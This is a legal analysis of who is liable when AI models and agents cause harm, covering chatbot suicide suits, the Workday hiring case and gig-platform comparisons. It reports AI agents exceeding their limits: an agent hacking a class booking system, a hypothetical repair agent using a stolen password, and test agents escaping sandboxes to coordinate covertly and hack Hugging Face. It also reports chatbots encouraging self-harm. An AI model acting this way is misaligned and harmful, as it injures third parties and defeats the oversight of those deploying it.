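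Courts have also been reluctant to treat ideas as products. In a 1991 case, two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat. A federal appeals court ruled that the publisher was not liable, because product liability covers the physical book and not the information in it. But the court accepted that aeronautical charts could be products, since pilots use them as technical tools, and suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be one too. A chatbot resembles the encyclopedia when it explains which mushrooms are edible, but is more like the chart when it calculates the dose for an insulin pump.

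The leading AI ruling distinguishes an app's design from its ideas. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with invented characters on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which made the app, along with its founders and Google. Character Technologies argued that product liability law did not apply to a service or to intangible ideas, according to a court filing quoted in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026).

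In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that she treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. A claim about the failure to check users' ages concerns the app's design, so it counts as a product claim. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment, though she allowed the company to raise its users' right to receive speech.

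The ruling came before trial, when a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, and it does not bind other courts. OpenAI is contesting the same point in California, where it has described ChatGPT as a "software based service", according to National Law Review. If the court agrees, claims that depend on product liability will fail, but negligence claims can continue.

A developer that supplies a model through an API has an even stronger argument that it sells a service, because it never hands over a copy, charges for use, and runs the model on its own servers. But every customer receives answers from the same pre-built model, so someone hurt by a flaw in its design is more like a person hurt by a mass-produced car than one hurt by a careless barber. The policy reasons for product liability, such as the manufacturer's ability to test the design and spread the cost of accidents,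 do not depend much on where the software runs.

An older case involved a developer and a separate user. New Jersey used a risk-assessment algorithm, developed by a private foundation, to help judges decide whom to release before trial. A man released under this system was accused of killing Christian Rodgers soon afterwards, and Rodgers's mother sued the foundation. In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that the algorithm was not a product under New Jersey law, because it was neither tangible nor commercially distributed. A developer that sells access to a frontier model through an API could not rely on every part of this decision, because the foundation did not sell its tool. But the ruling shows that a bystander's claim can fail because the software is not legally a product, before a court examines whether it was defective.

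Even if a model is a product, the claimant must prove a defect. Many states require her to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, which makes the claim resemble negligence. National Law Review notes that developers may call this test unsuitable because they often cannot trace an answer to specific programming. Claimants can respond by proposing a safeguard, without explaining how the model works internally. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), one complaint alleges that OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm.

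### Suppliers of parts

If a model is a product, a developer that supplies it to a deployer looks like a component supplier. Section 5 of the products Restatement makes such a supplier liable for harm in either of two situations:

- The component itself was defective, and the defect caused the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the design of the finished product, the integration made that product defective, and this defect caused the harm.

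In the hardware shop example, the shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the resulting gas injures his neighbour. If the model gives the same dangerous advice in any app, and the developer could have prevented this with better training, the neighbour can argue that the model was a defective component. Suppose instead that the model normally warns against the mixture, but the shop gave it a faulty product guide and told it to follow the guide without question. The model may then be sound, and the fault lies in how the shop used it. The developer would be liable for that fault only if it had substantially participated in the chatbot's design, for example by having its engineers choose the guide and write the instructions.

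Ordinary technical advice is normally not enough. The rule is based on the assumption that the maker of a general-purpose part, such as a valve or a switch, cannot be an expert in every machine that might contain it. This fits many API developers quite well, because they cannot study the dangers of every customer's business.

Unlike a valve maker, though, the developer still runs its part after the sale and can change it, so a claimant could argue that it continues to participate. But the rule concerns participation in the product's design, and a developer that applies the same filter to everyone has not necessarily helped design this shop's chatbot. No leading decision has settled how the rule applies to an API.

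Garcia's case against Google came closest to testing it. Character Technologies' founders had worked on chatbots at Google before starting the company, and Garcia alleged that Google had contributed money, staff and technology to the app. Google denied creating or managing the app. Judge Conway allowed the component claim to proceed because Garcia had alleged that Google substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. She also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly assisted Character Technologies' wrongdoing, partly by providing cloud services.

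The alleged relationship between Google and Character Technologies was much closer than that between a developer and an ordinary API customer. Character Technologies trained its own models, and Google was not simply answering requests from another company's app. A shop that opens an API account online has no former colleagues at the developer and probably never speaks to its engineers. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and other families on undisclosed terms. Character Technologies announced its bankruptcy that October. The settlement gave the families a result without a trial, but no jury examined what Google had done and no appeals court reviewed the component ruling.

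### What a developer should foresee

A negligence claim does not depend on whether a model is a product. Developers usually reply that they owed the victim no duty of care, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that somebody misused the model.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him information about methods. OpenAI replied in November that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's misuse of ChatGPT. It said that its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without parental consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

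Misuse is a stronger defence when the company could not have expected it. A manufacturer may have to guard against misuse it can foresee, just as carmakers design for crashes even though drivers are not supposed to crash. A company that writes a rule against discussing self-harm has evidently considered that users might discuss it. The user's conduct may still reduce the damages or break the chain of causation, and American courts have often treated suicide as the victim's own act.

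In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The order covers *Raine* (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The judge paused the cases until a trial judge could take them over. The Raines appear to have neither a ruling on the merits nor a trial date. On 14 October four more people filed private suits in San Francisco, and their lawyers expect those suits to join the coordinated cases (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The same day, eight state attorneys general announced suits accusing OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety.

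Some of the cases concern people who had never used the chatbot. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly supported his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate is suing OpenAI in California's state courts, and OpenAI has so far failed to stop a federal suit as well, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Because Adams was a third party, OpenAI cannot rely on its terms of use against her and has to argue about duty, causation and foreseeability.

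OpenAI makes those arguments in a Florida case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. National Law Review reports that a victim's family has also accused OpenAI of negligent entrustment, a claim that usually concerns someone who lends a car or a gun to a person plainly unfit to have it. The comparison is stronger if OpenAI had seen signs of danger in the gunman's conversations than if it had merely given him an account.

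OpenAI both developed and operated ChatGPT in all of these cases. A developer that supplies its model through an API can argue that it knew less about the user and that the deployer was supposed to supervise them. How much this argument helps depends on the kind of error. A developer can foresee the danger of a model that tends to encourage suicidal users in any app, without knowing the deployer's business. But if the danger arises only because a clinic connected the model to the wrong patient's records, the clinic is much better placed to foresee it.

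In a 2016 asbestos case, the California Supreme Court held that a supplier can meet its duty to warn the eventual users by relying on the buyer to warn them. The supplier must adequately warn the buyer, or sell to one that already knows the danger, and must actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to pass the warning on. Selling to an expert company is not enough by itself. By analogy, a developer that tells deployers to warn their users has some protection, but less if it knows that they rarely do so. A warning also does not excuse a dangerous design.

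Executives at AI developers have warned publicly about the technology's risks, and VandeHei and Allen expect claimants to quote those warnings as proof that harm was foreseeable. They expect the companies to reply that they spoke openly about the dangers and worked to reduce them. A general warning that AI could be catastrophic does not prove that a company knew its model gave bad advice about cleaning products. Internal tests and complaints would be better evidence, but the claimant may see them only if her case survives until each side has to hand over documents. *Challenges for Foundation Model Liability and Regulatory Regimes* (2025) identifies proof as a serious obstacle under American law, along with statutes that require a claimant to show what the defendant knew or intended.

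### Losing only money

The bank customer who paid a £4,000 repayment charge would have a much weaker claim against an American developer than someone who was physically injured. Product liability covers injury to people and damage to property other than the defective product. It normally excludes purely financial loss, and the economic loss rule limits negligence claims in a similar way. After a gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, local businesses sued for the income they lost when thousands of residents moved out. The California Supreme Court rejected their negligence claims in 2019 because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property.

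The rule protects defendants from claims without an obvious limit. A faulty model could give the same wrong answer about tax to customers of a thousand accounting apps, and those customers' employees and creditors might lose money as well. Courts generally expect people to deal with such risks through contracts, but the bank's customer has no contract with the developer.

Negligent misrepresentation is an exception, and it is how Moffatt recovered the extra fare. American law generally limits the claim to a person or limited group that the defendant meant to guide with the information, or knew its customer would guide with it. The bank offers its chatbot to guide customers like her, so the exception may cover her claim against the bank. She could argue that the developer's servers composed the false sentence, but the developer would answer that it supplied a general tool to the bank, did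 not know about her mortgage and never undertook to advise her. For purely financial loss, the deployer is likely to be the only realistic defendant unless the developer lied or a consumer statute applies.

### When a vendor takes part in a decision

An injured person can also sue a supplier under discrimination law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used software from Workday, and all of them turned him down. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

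Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs, but federal employment laws also cover an employer's agents, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Mobley could proceed on that basis. He had alleged that employers delegated to Workday their traditional task of deciding which applicants to reject and which to advance. The judge contrasted this with software that only applies an employer's criteria, as a spreadsheet does when someone sorts it. She declined to treat software decision-makers differently from human ones because doing so could greatly weaken the discrimination laws. She did not decide whether the tools had discriminated.

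This is almost the reverse of the argument over Uber. Passengers try to hold the platform, the larger company, liable by arguing that the driver it hired out acted for it, whereas Mobley tries to hold the vendor liable by arguing that it acted for the employers it supplied. Mobley's approach could help applicants because a single case might deal with a tool used by hundreds of employers. Someone who sued each employer separately might never discover the pattern.

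That advantage is now in dispute. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed older applicants to bring a collective action, and more than 15,000 have joined. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the court had again refused to dismiss discrimination claims. At a hearing that month, the judge questioned Workday's "odd" argument that California's civil rights laws did not apply, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

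On 10 November Workday asked the court to break up the age collective and opposed broader class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenged". Workday argued that two companies had built the three disputed features, using different data, and that each employer chose whether to switch them on and how to configure them. If these differences are as large as Workday claims, a single trial could be unfair to it. But if the court accepted the argument, each applicant would have to find out alone which feature had processed each of their applications.

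Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that the hearing is set for 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, the 15,000 applicants would have to bring separate claims. Employers could still be held liable whatever the outcome. Mills adds that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred them from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

Mobley's case involves separate companies, but they divide the work differently from a deployer and a frontier developer. Workday supplies finished hiring software, which makes it closer to the firm that sells a bank its chatbot. If an employer instead built its own screening tool on a general-purpose model and instructed it to prefer recent graduates, the developer could say that it only supplied the means to apply the employer's criteria. Mobley's theory would fit better if the employer asked the model to choose the best candidates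 and rejected everyone else, but an applicant would still have to show that the employer had delegated the decision to the developer rather than just used its software.

### Claims by type of harm

The table assumes that a deployer in North America uses another company's model through an API. The details vary by state and province.

| Harm | Claim against the deployer | Claim against the developer |
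|---|---|---|
| Physical injury | Negligence, or product liability if the chatbot or the device containing it is a product | Negligence, or product liability if the model is a defective product or the developer substantially participated in integrating it |
| Purely financial loss | Breach of contract or negligent misrepresentation | Usually none without a contract, fraud or a consumer statute that applies |
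| Discrimination | Discrimination law, if the deployer is an employer or another business that the law covers | Possibly discrimination law, if the deployer delegated the decision to the developer |
| Defamation | Defamation, if the deployer published a false statement and was sufficiently at fault | Possibly defamation, if a court treats the developer as a publisher too and finds it sufficiently at fault |

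## Who answers when an AI agent exceeds its instructions

An AI agent carries out tasks by operating other software, so it can cause harm directly, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer usually causes harm only when somebody acts on it. An agent can send emails, buy goods and log in to accounts, sometimes in ways that neither the deployer nor the developer asked for. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer.

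If a human assistant had done this, the other customer could have sued him, and his employer might have been vicariously liable. She cannot sue the agent, and it is unclear whether anyone is vicariously liable for what it did.

### A wrong without a wrongdoer

An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee committed a tort, which is usually a breach of a legal duty. For example, a driver who runs a red light breaches his duty to the pedestrian he hits. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, an essay from the legal research organisation LawAI, explains that the law imposes duties on people and companies but not on AI models. A model therefore has no duty to breach, so there is no tort for which the company could be vicariously liable. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reached the same conclusion about English law.

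An AI agent is often plainly working for the deployer, but the difficulty is that it cannot commit a wrong. This differs from the gig cases, where the driver's wrong is often plain and the parties dispute whether he was working for Uber.

If courts applied vicarious liability to agents, a company could not escape it just by showing that the agent had exceeded its instructions. Employers are generally liable when employees do their jobs in a forbidden way. In an English case from 1862, a London bus company had to pay after its driver blocked a rival's bus and caused an accident, even though the company had told its drivers not to obstruct other buses. An agent that hacks a booking system to get the booking its user wanted is in much the same position as that driver.

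As the law stands, a court would probably treat the agent as a tool and ask whether the company was careless, for instance by giving the agent too much access. The claimant may not need to know how the model works. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that the company needs to have foreseen only the kind of harm, not exactly what the agent would do. They argue that deployers should now expect agents to take unauthorised actions, because there are published cases of agents doing so.

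Negligence requires a standard of care, and Axios notes that norms for reasonable AI safety are only now emerging. A company might also take every reasonable precaution and still cause harm. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties.

### Proposals for making the company answer

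A court could pretend that the agent was a human employee. If a person who did the same things would have committed a tort, the court would hold the company liable as the employer. LawAI calls this the "Fictive Approach". It requires no new legal category, and it matches how people already talk when they say that a chatbot infringed copyright. It would work well in the fitness class example, since a person who hacked the booking system would clearly have done wrong.

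The comparison is harder when an agent does something no person could do, such as copying itself or dealing with hundreds of people at once. Carelessness would be especially hard to judge. An agent might read thousands of pages in a minute and then miss something any adult would notice, and a jury would have to decide what a reasonable person with those abilities would have done. LawAI adds that the fiction does not work for laws written only for AI, because no human could break them.

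LawAI would rather impose real legal duties on AI agents, without giving them rights. An agent could then commit a tort, and the ordinary rule that employers are liable for their employees' torts would apply. Courts could also develop rules for AI, for example on when several copies of a model count as one actor. But an agent has no money to pay damages, so its duties would matter mainly because they made a company liable. A legislature could impose that liability directly. Some people may also see legal duties as a step towards legal personhood. LawAI accepts that such duties would make it easier to grant AI systems rights later, but denies that they would require granting them.

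Neither approach settles whose agent the AI is. When a deployer uses an API, the AI follows the deployer's instructions but runs on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and the developer's training shapes its behaviour. Courts face a similar question when one business lends a worker to another, and they usually look at who controlled the work. English law sometimes makes both businesses vicariously liable, which might also work when a deployer and a developer share control.

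Strict liability would avoid the question of whether the agent did wrong. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, proposed a version of it to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026. According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, he would make developers and deployers strictly liable for serious physical injury or death connected to an AI-related cyber incident. This rule would not compensate the person who lost her place in the fitness class.

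American courts impose strict liability for some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, because a serious risk remains even when everyone is careful. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to do the same to AI makers under current law. Blycha and colleagues object that strict liability would discourage companies from using agents unless they had a practical way to manage and insure the risk. They are promoting their own system for registering agents and linking them to responsible companies, so they have a reason to stress flaws in the alternatives. But a small deployer that cannot get insurance may decide not to use an agent.

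### What AB 316 changes

California's AB 316, which has applied since January 2026, bars defendants from blaming harm on an AI system's autonomy. A careless defendant can sometimes escape liability if someone else's independent act came between the carelessness and the harm. If a garage leaves a customer's car unlocked and a thief runs someone over with it, the garage may argue that the thief caused the injury. AB 316 should stop a company from making the same argument about its own AI agent.

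AB 316 leaves other defences in place. A company can argue that the harm would have happened anyway, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person or company was more at fault. The claimant must still prove negligence, a defect or some other ground for liability. The law does not make a company liable for an AI agent's conduct in the way an employer is liable for an employee's torts.

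AB 316 bars a company from arguing that an AI agent acted on its own, but the company can still argue that no reasonable company would have expected the agent to do what it did. These arguments may be hard to tell apart, so how much the law helps victims will depend partly on whether judges let companies rephrase the first as the second.

### Agents that escaped from tests

In 2026 several developers disclosed that models they were testing had entered other organisations' real systems. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, which announced on 16 July that a swarm of AI agents had hacked part of its infrastructure. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), OpenAI said five days later that the agents were its own and had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes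 after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of those agents carried out the attack.

Anthropic disclosed four break-ins between July and September. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. According to CNN and *The Indian Express*, Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

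If a person did these things, prosecutors could charge them with hacking. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Ohm told the senators that hacking laws may be harder to apply to agents because some require proof of intent, a standard written for humans. Treating the agent as a human would not help much with Hugging Face either, because a court would first have to decide whether it was dealing with one hacker or 700.

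In each of these incidents the developer was running its own model. No deployer chose the task or granted the access, so OpenAI cannot blame a customer for what happened to Hugging Face. The incidents raise the question of how the law treats an agent's actions, but not of how a court would divide liability between a developer and a deployer.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco. He blames OpenAI's own decisions, so he does not need to show that the agents committed a tort. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, the complaint calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, when it knew they were dangerous.

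*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI ignored signs of an escape in the weeks before the attack and that, during testing, it removes safeguards that its public models have.

He relies on two legal grounds:

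- **Unfair competition:** California bars unfair, unlawful and deceptive business practices, and Bonta says that OpenAI misled the public about safety. The state does not generally have to prove carelessness or intent.
- **Public nuisance:** the state has to show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. This may be difficult, because the known break-ins mainly affected particular organisations. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices also put critical infrastructure and the public at risk.

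OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The comparison with other labs could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it also makes it harder for the company to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

Bonta wants the court to order changes, make OpenAI give up profits from the practices and restore money that people and organisations lost. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant, though it could count violations in other ways. The court-ordered changes and the forfeited profits are therefore likely to matter more than the penalties. If Hugging Face wants damages,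 it will probably have to sue itself.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would work better than new safety rules, but legal experts say those laws may not be strong enough (Eastland, 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to change the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and introduced their AI Agent Accountability Act at the start of October (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

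*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that a US Senate bill on AI agents would create criminal and civil liability, with different standards for operators and developers. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of it. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases.

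These standards depend on what the company knew and did, so nobody has to prove what the agent intended. They are also stricter for developers than for operators. Before he introduced the bill, Hawley described it as making AI firms liable for "reckless design", which suggests that a firm would be liable only if it disregarded a serious risk it knew about. The standard that 葉 reports is closer to negligence. A frontier developer could hardly claim not to know that its models can hack, so most disputes would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable.

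Unlike some other federal and model bills, this one covers only hacking, so it would not help someone whose agent bought the wrong house insurance. Ohm also suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the hacking statute for losses caused by an agent's cyberattack.

### A dripping tap and a burst water heater

Suppose a property manager in California builds an agent to arrange repairs, using a developer's model through an API. A tenant reports a dripping tap, and the manager tells the agent to get a plumber that day. The plumbing firm's online calendar is full, so the agent logs in with a staff password it finds in an old email and moves another customer's appointment to the next day. The plumber was going to replace that customer's water heater, which bursts overnight and causes $60,000 of damage.

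The homeowner would probably sue the property manager first. She would argue that the manager was careless to give an agent access to years of email and let it act without approval when such agents were known to get around restrictions. She could add that the manager would have had to pay if an employee had done the same thing to get the tap fixed. A court may reject this comparison because the agent cannot commit a tort, which would leave her with the negligence claim.

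AB 316 prevents the manager from arguing that the agent acted autonomously. The manager would instead say that it had asked for an ordinary booking, that a small business could not have foreseen a break-in, and that the model was at fault. It could also blame the plumbing firm for emailing a password and never changing it.

The developer would reply that the manager chose the task, connected the agent to the inbox and ignored a contract term requiring the manager to set limits and review the agent's actions. That reply is good if the model normally stops at a login page and the manager had told it to get the appointment by any means, but poor if the developer's own tests had shown that the model used any password it came across, because the same thing could then happen in many other products. To prove that the tests had shown this, the homeowner would need the results, which the developer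 holds.

Both companies could also dispute causation, since the plumber might not have had the right part that day. Ohm's strict liability rule would not help the homeowner, because nobody was hurt. Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, the manager would probably not be liable, because it did not know the agent would hack anything. The developer's liability would depend on its safeguards.

Suppose a jury finds the developer 50 per cent responsible, the manager 40 per cent and the plumbing firm 10 per cent. California keeps joint and several liability for economic losses such as repair costs, so the homeowner could collect the full $60,000 from any one of them. If the developer paid, a broad enough indemnity could shift the whole loss to the manager.

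## Where the comparison with gig platforms holds and where it fails

The property manager whose agent broke into the plumber's calendar is in much the same position as an Uber driver. The injured homeowner would sue the manager first, and the manager works under terms that a larger company wrote and may have to pay for a fault in something that company controls. But the manager built the agent and connected it to an inbox, whereas drivers don't design the service they work for.

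| Part | On a gig platform | Behind an API |
|---|---|---|
| Interposed contract | Strong. The platform writes the terms for both customer and worker. | Weak. The developer writes the deployer's terms, but the deployer makes its own contracts with customers. |
| Retained control | Strong. The platform sets fares, allocates jobs and closes accounts. | Strong over the model, weak over its use. |
| Disclaimed relationship | Strong. The platform denies that it employs the worker, and often that it provides the service. | Strong. The developer supplies the model "as is" and makes the deployer responsible for its output. |
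| Withheld information | Strong. The platform decides what each side may know. | Strong, but the deployer also knows things that the developer does not. |
| A party unable to pay | Common, unless insurance covers the loss. | Depends on the deployer. |

### Contracts and control

Uber puts itself between a driver and a passenger who could have dealt with each other directly. An AI developer that supplies a bank's chatbot does not come between the bank and its customer in this way, because they would have a contract even without the chatbot. A customer misled by the chatbot can therefore sue the bank, which made her a promise. Under Uber's agency terms, only the driver promises the passenger a journey.

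AI developers resemble gig platforms most closely in the control they have. A developer can monitor deployers and suspend their access, much as Uber does with drivers. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that a developer can make users prove their identity before they get certain capabilities, and can cut off a deployer's access even to a version of the model that the deployer has customised.

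Uber controls more of the business, though. It sets the fare and chooses the passenger, while a developer sets only what the bank pays for the model, not what the bank charges for a mortgage or whom it lends to. But a driver can switch to a rival app the same evening, whereas software built around one model's quirks may be expensive to move to another, as Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*. Losing access could therefore hurt a small deployer more than it hurts a driver who works for two platforms. Large business customers, however, can have considerable influence over developers, as Hopkins and colleagues note.

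### Disclaimers, secrets and money

Uber's claim that it did not provide transport was hard to reconcile with how it ran the service. An AI developer that denies giving mortgage advice is mostly right, because the bank that deployed its model decided to offer the advice. A court can disregard a false description of a relationship, but the developer's description is largely accurate. The developer has a weaker case for making the deployer solely responsible for the output of a model that the developer trained.

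McPeak (2024) argues in *The Gig Is Rigged* that gig companies shift risk by combining worker classification with many other tactics from different areas of law. AI developers' standard terms also combine several tactics, including liability caps, broad indemnities and arbitration. The lawyers Loring and Sevener (2025) describe the result as a "liability squeeze". Courts have begun to let victims sue AI vendors, as in the Workday case, while vendors' contracts push the cost back to customers who cannot fully audit the software.

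Secrecy has a different purpose in the two settings. *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, a nine-month study of Uber drivers' experiences, found that the company's control over drivers depended on knowing more than they did. AI developers mainly keep secrets from competitors. Reed and colleagues think commercial confidentiality is the most likely reason companies do not pass knowledge of risks down the AI supply chain, and add that a company may not know it has created a risk. A law could end Uber's secrecy about fares by requiring it to show drivers what passengers pay. But a developer that disclosed everything it knew still could not warn a bank about a danger that arises only when the model reads the bank's own documents.

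Deployers differ most in their ability to pay. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) describes the businesses that adapt AI models as a large and varied group. Its examples range from Agentforce, a product of the software company Salesforce, to individual developers. A global bank can easily refund 200 customers. Someone who sells a therapy app from home may be no more able than a driver to pay for a serious injury. They may also be less likely to have insurance, since many American states require it for ride-hailing trips but not for chatbots. The comparison with gig work is therefore closest for a small deployer on standard terms and weakest for a large company that negotiated its own.

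### Differences that widen the gap

Uber wants passengers to know its name, which helped one passenger in Arizona win $8.5 million. Most of an AI deployer's customers never see the developer's name, so a victim whose claim depends on who appeared to provide the service can usually sue only the deployer.

A more important difference is that there is no human wrongdoer when an AI model causes harm. An arbitrator could hold Uber vicariously liable for Emily Normandin-Parker's death because her driver had been negligent, but an AI model cannot commit a tort. Ramakrishnan calls this kind of gap a "remedial black-hole problem" and gives the example of a carelessly released AI sales agent that defrauds a customer. The customer could sue a human salesman for fraud, but here she may get nothing, because negligence law rarely covers purely financial loss. A child who suffers severe distress but no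 physical injury after sexualised conversations with a chatbot could face the same problem.

Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise that developers have a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. Developers would then be liable for their own carelessness, and nobody would have to treat the model as a wrongdoer.

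Gig workers have also exposed platforms' control by suing over their own pay. Aslam and Farrar's case produced a detailed public account of how Uber ran its service. An AI model has no wages to claim, so the party most like a gig worker here is the deployer. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, lists app developers beside gig workers among the people who depend on platforms. But a deployer with a complaint against the AI developer usually has to take it to private arbitration, where the public learns little.

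The moral case for protecting gig workers does not apply to models either. Halliday, in *On the (Mis)classification of Paid Labor*, argues that employees give up some freedom in return for security, especially a steady income. On this view, a platform treats its workers unfairly when it restricts their freedom without providing that security, and it can fix this by offering more of either. This is a good reason to give couriers sick pay, but it has no bearing on who should compensate the victim of a faulty model.

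Some gig rules could still be useful because they divide debts between companies. Article 3 of the EU's Platform Work Directive covers couriers who work for a platform through a subcontractor. Sanders, in *Article 3 in the platform work directive on intermediaries*, asks whether this provision creates joint liability or joint employment, and expects its effects to differ widely between countries because the wording is ambiguous. Joint employment would make no sense for a chatbot, but a legislature could make its developer and deployer jointly liable in a similar way.

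### Differences that narrow the gap

Many deployers can pay, which may be all the victim needs. If a court orders a bank that deployed an AI system to refund a customer, the customer doesn't need to know that a developer was involved.

An AI developer made the model that failed, whereas Uber recruits its drivers. A passenger who wants to prove that Uber itself was careless therefore has to criticise its background checks, its warnings or how it matches riders with drivers. The victim of a faulty model can criticise how the developer trained and tested it. Other victims' cases may also help her, because thousands of products can share the same model and the same flaw, while one driver's record is little evidence about the next driver.

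She would still have to prove carelessness, and Ramakrishnan proposes a rule to make this easier. If a model clearly malfunctioned, for instance by encouraging a child to kill himself, a jury could infer from this alone that the developer was careless. The family would not need an expert to explain what the developer did wrong. Unlike product liability, the rule would apply even if a court considered the model a service.

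A deployer's choice of how to use a model can make it easier or harder for a victim to get compensation. Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. On that basis, a clinic that turned a general-purpose model into a tool for calculating drug doses would bear most of the responsibility for an overdose. This is fair to the developer and gives the patient an obvious defendant. But if the clinic is bankrupt and the developer can show that the clinic chose the use, the patient may get nothing. Uber cannot use this defence, because Uber, not the driver, decided that the app would be used for taxi rides.

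### Scholars who compare AI with workers

Researchers have written a lot about blurred responsibility in AI supply chains. *No One to Blame* (2026), a research review, sorts the reasons nobody answers for AI, including gaps between provider, deployer and user, into nine categories. Direct comparisons with gig work are much rarer. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* comes close to one, noting that companies designed ride-sharing partly to minimise their exposure to tort claims. It adds that software has mostly escaped such claims too, and that AI may end this.

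The most developed comparison is with ordinary employment. *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis 2022) proposes that a company should be liable for some algorithms as if they were human employees. A company "employs" an algorithm if it has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it. As in Prassl and Risak's theory of the employer, the test depends on what the company does, not on how its contracts describe the relationship. Under this test, the bank and the developer could both be employers of the mortgage chatbot, since each has some control over it and makes money from it. A court would still have to decide how much control is substantial, which the two companies would dispute even without the theory.

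In *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, Brady objects that an employee can depart from the company's plans, while an AI system carries out the company's design. Brady would therefore treat the system as part of the company. This works best when a company builds the system for itself. A model behind an API carries out the designs of both its developer and the company using it, so it is unclear which company it would be part of.

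Ramakrishnan's more practical objection is that asking whether the model behaved reasonably can give the wrong answer about the developer. Suppose a model tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is edible. If the model invented the answer, a court could compare it to a careless professional. But if it found the answer in a bad database the developer supplied, the model may have behaved reasonably. The developer would then escape vicarious liability, even though its own carelessness caused the poisoning.

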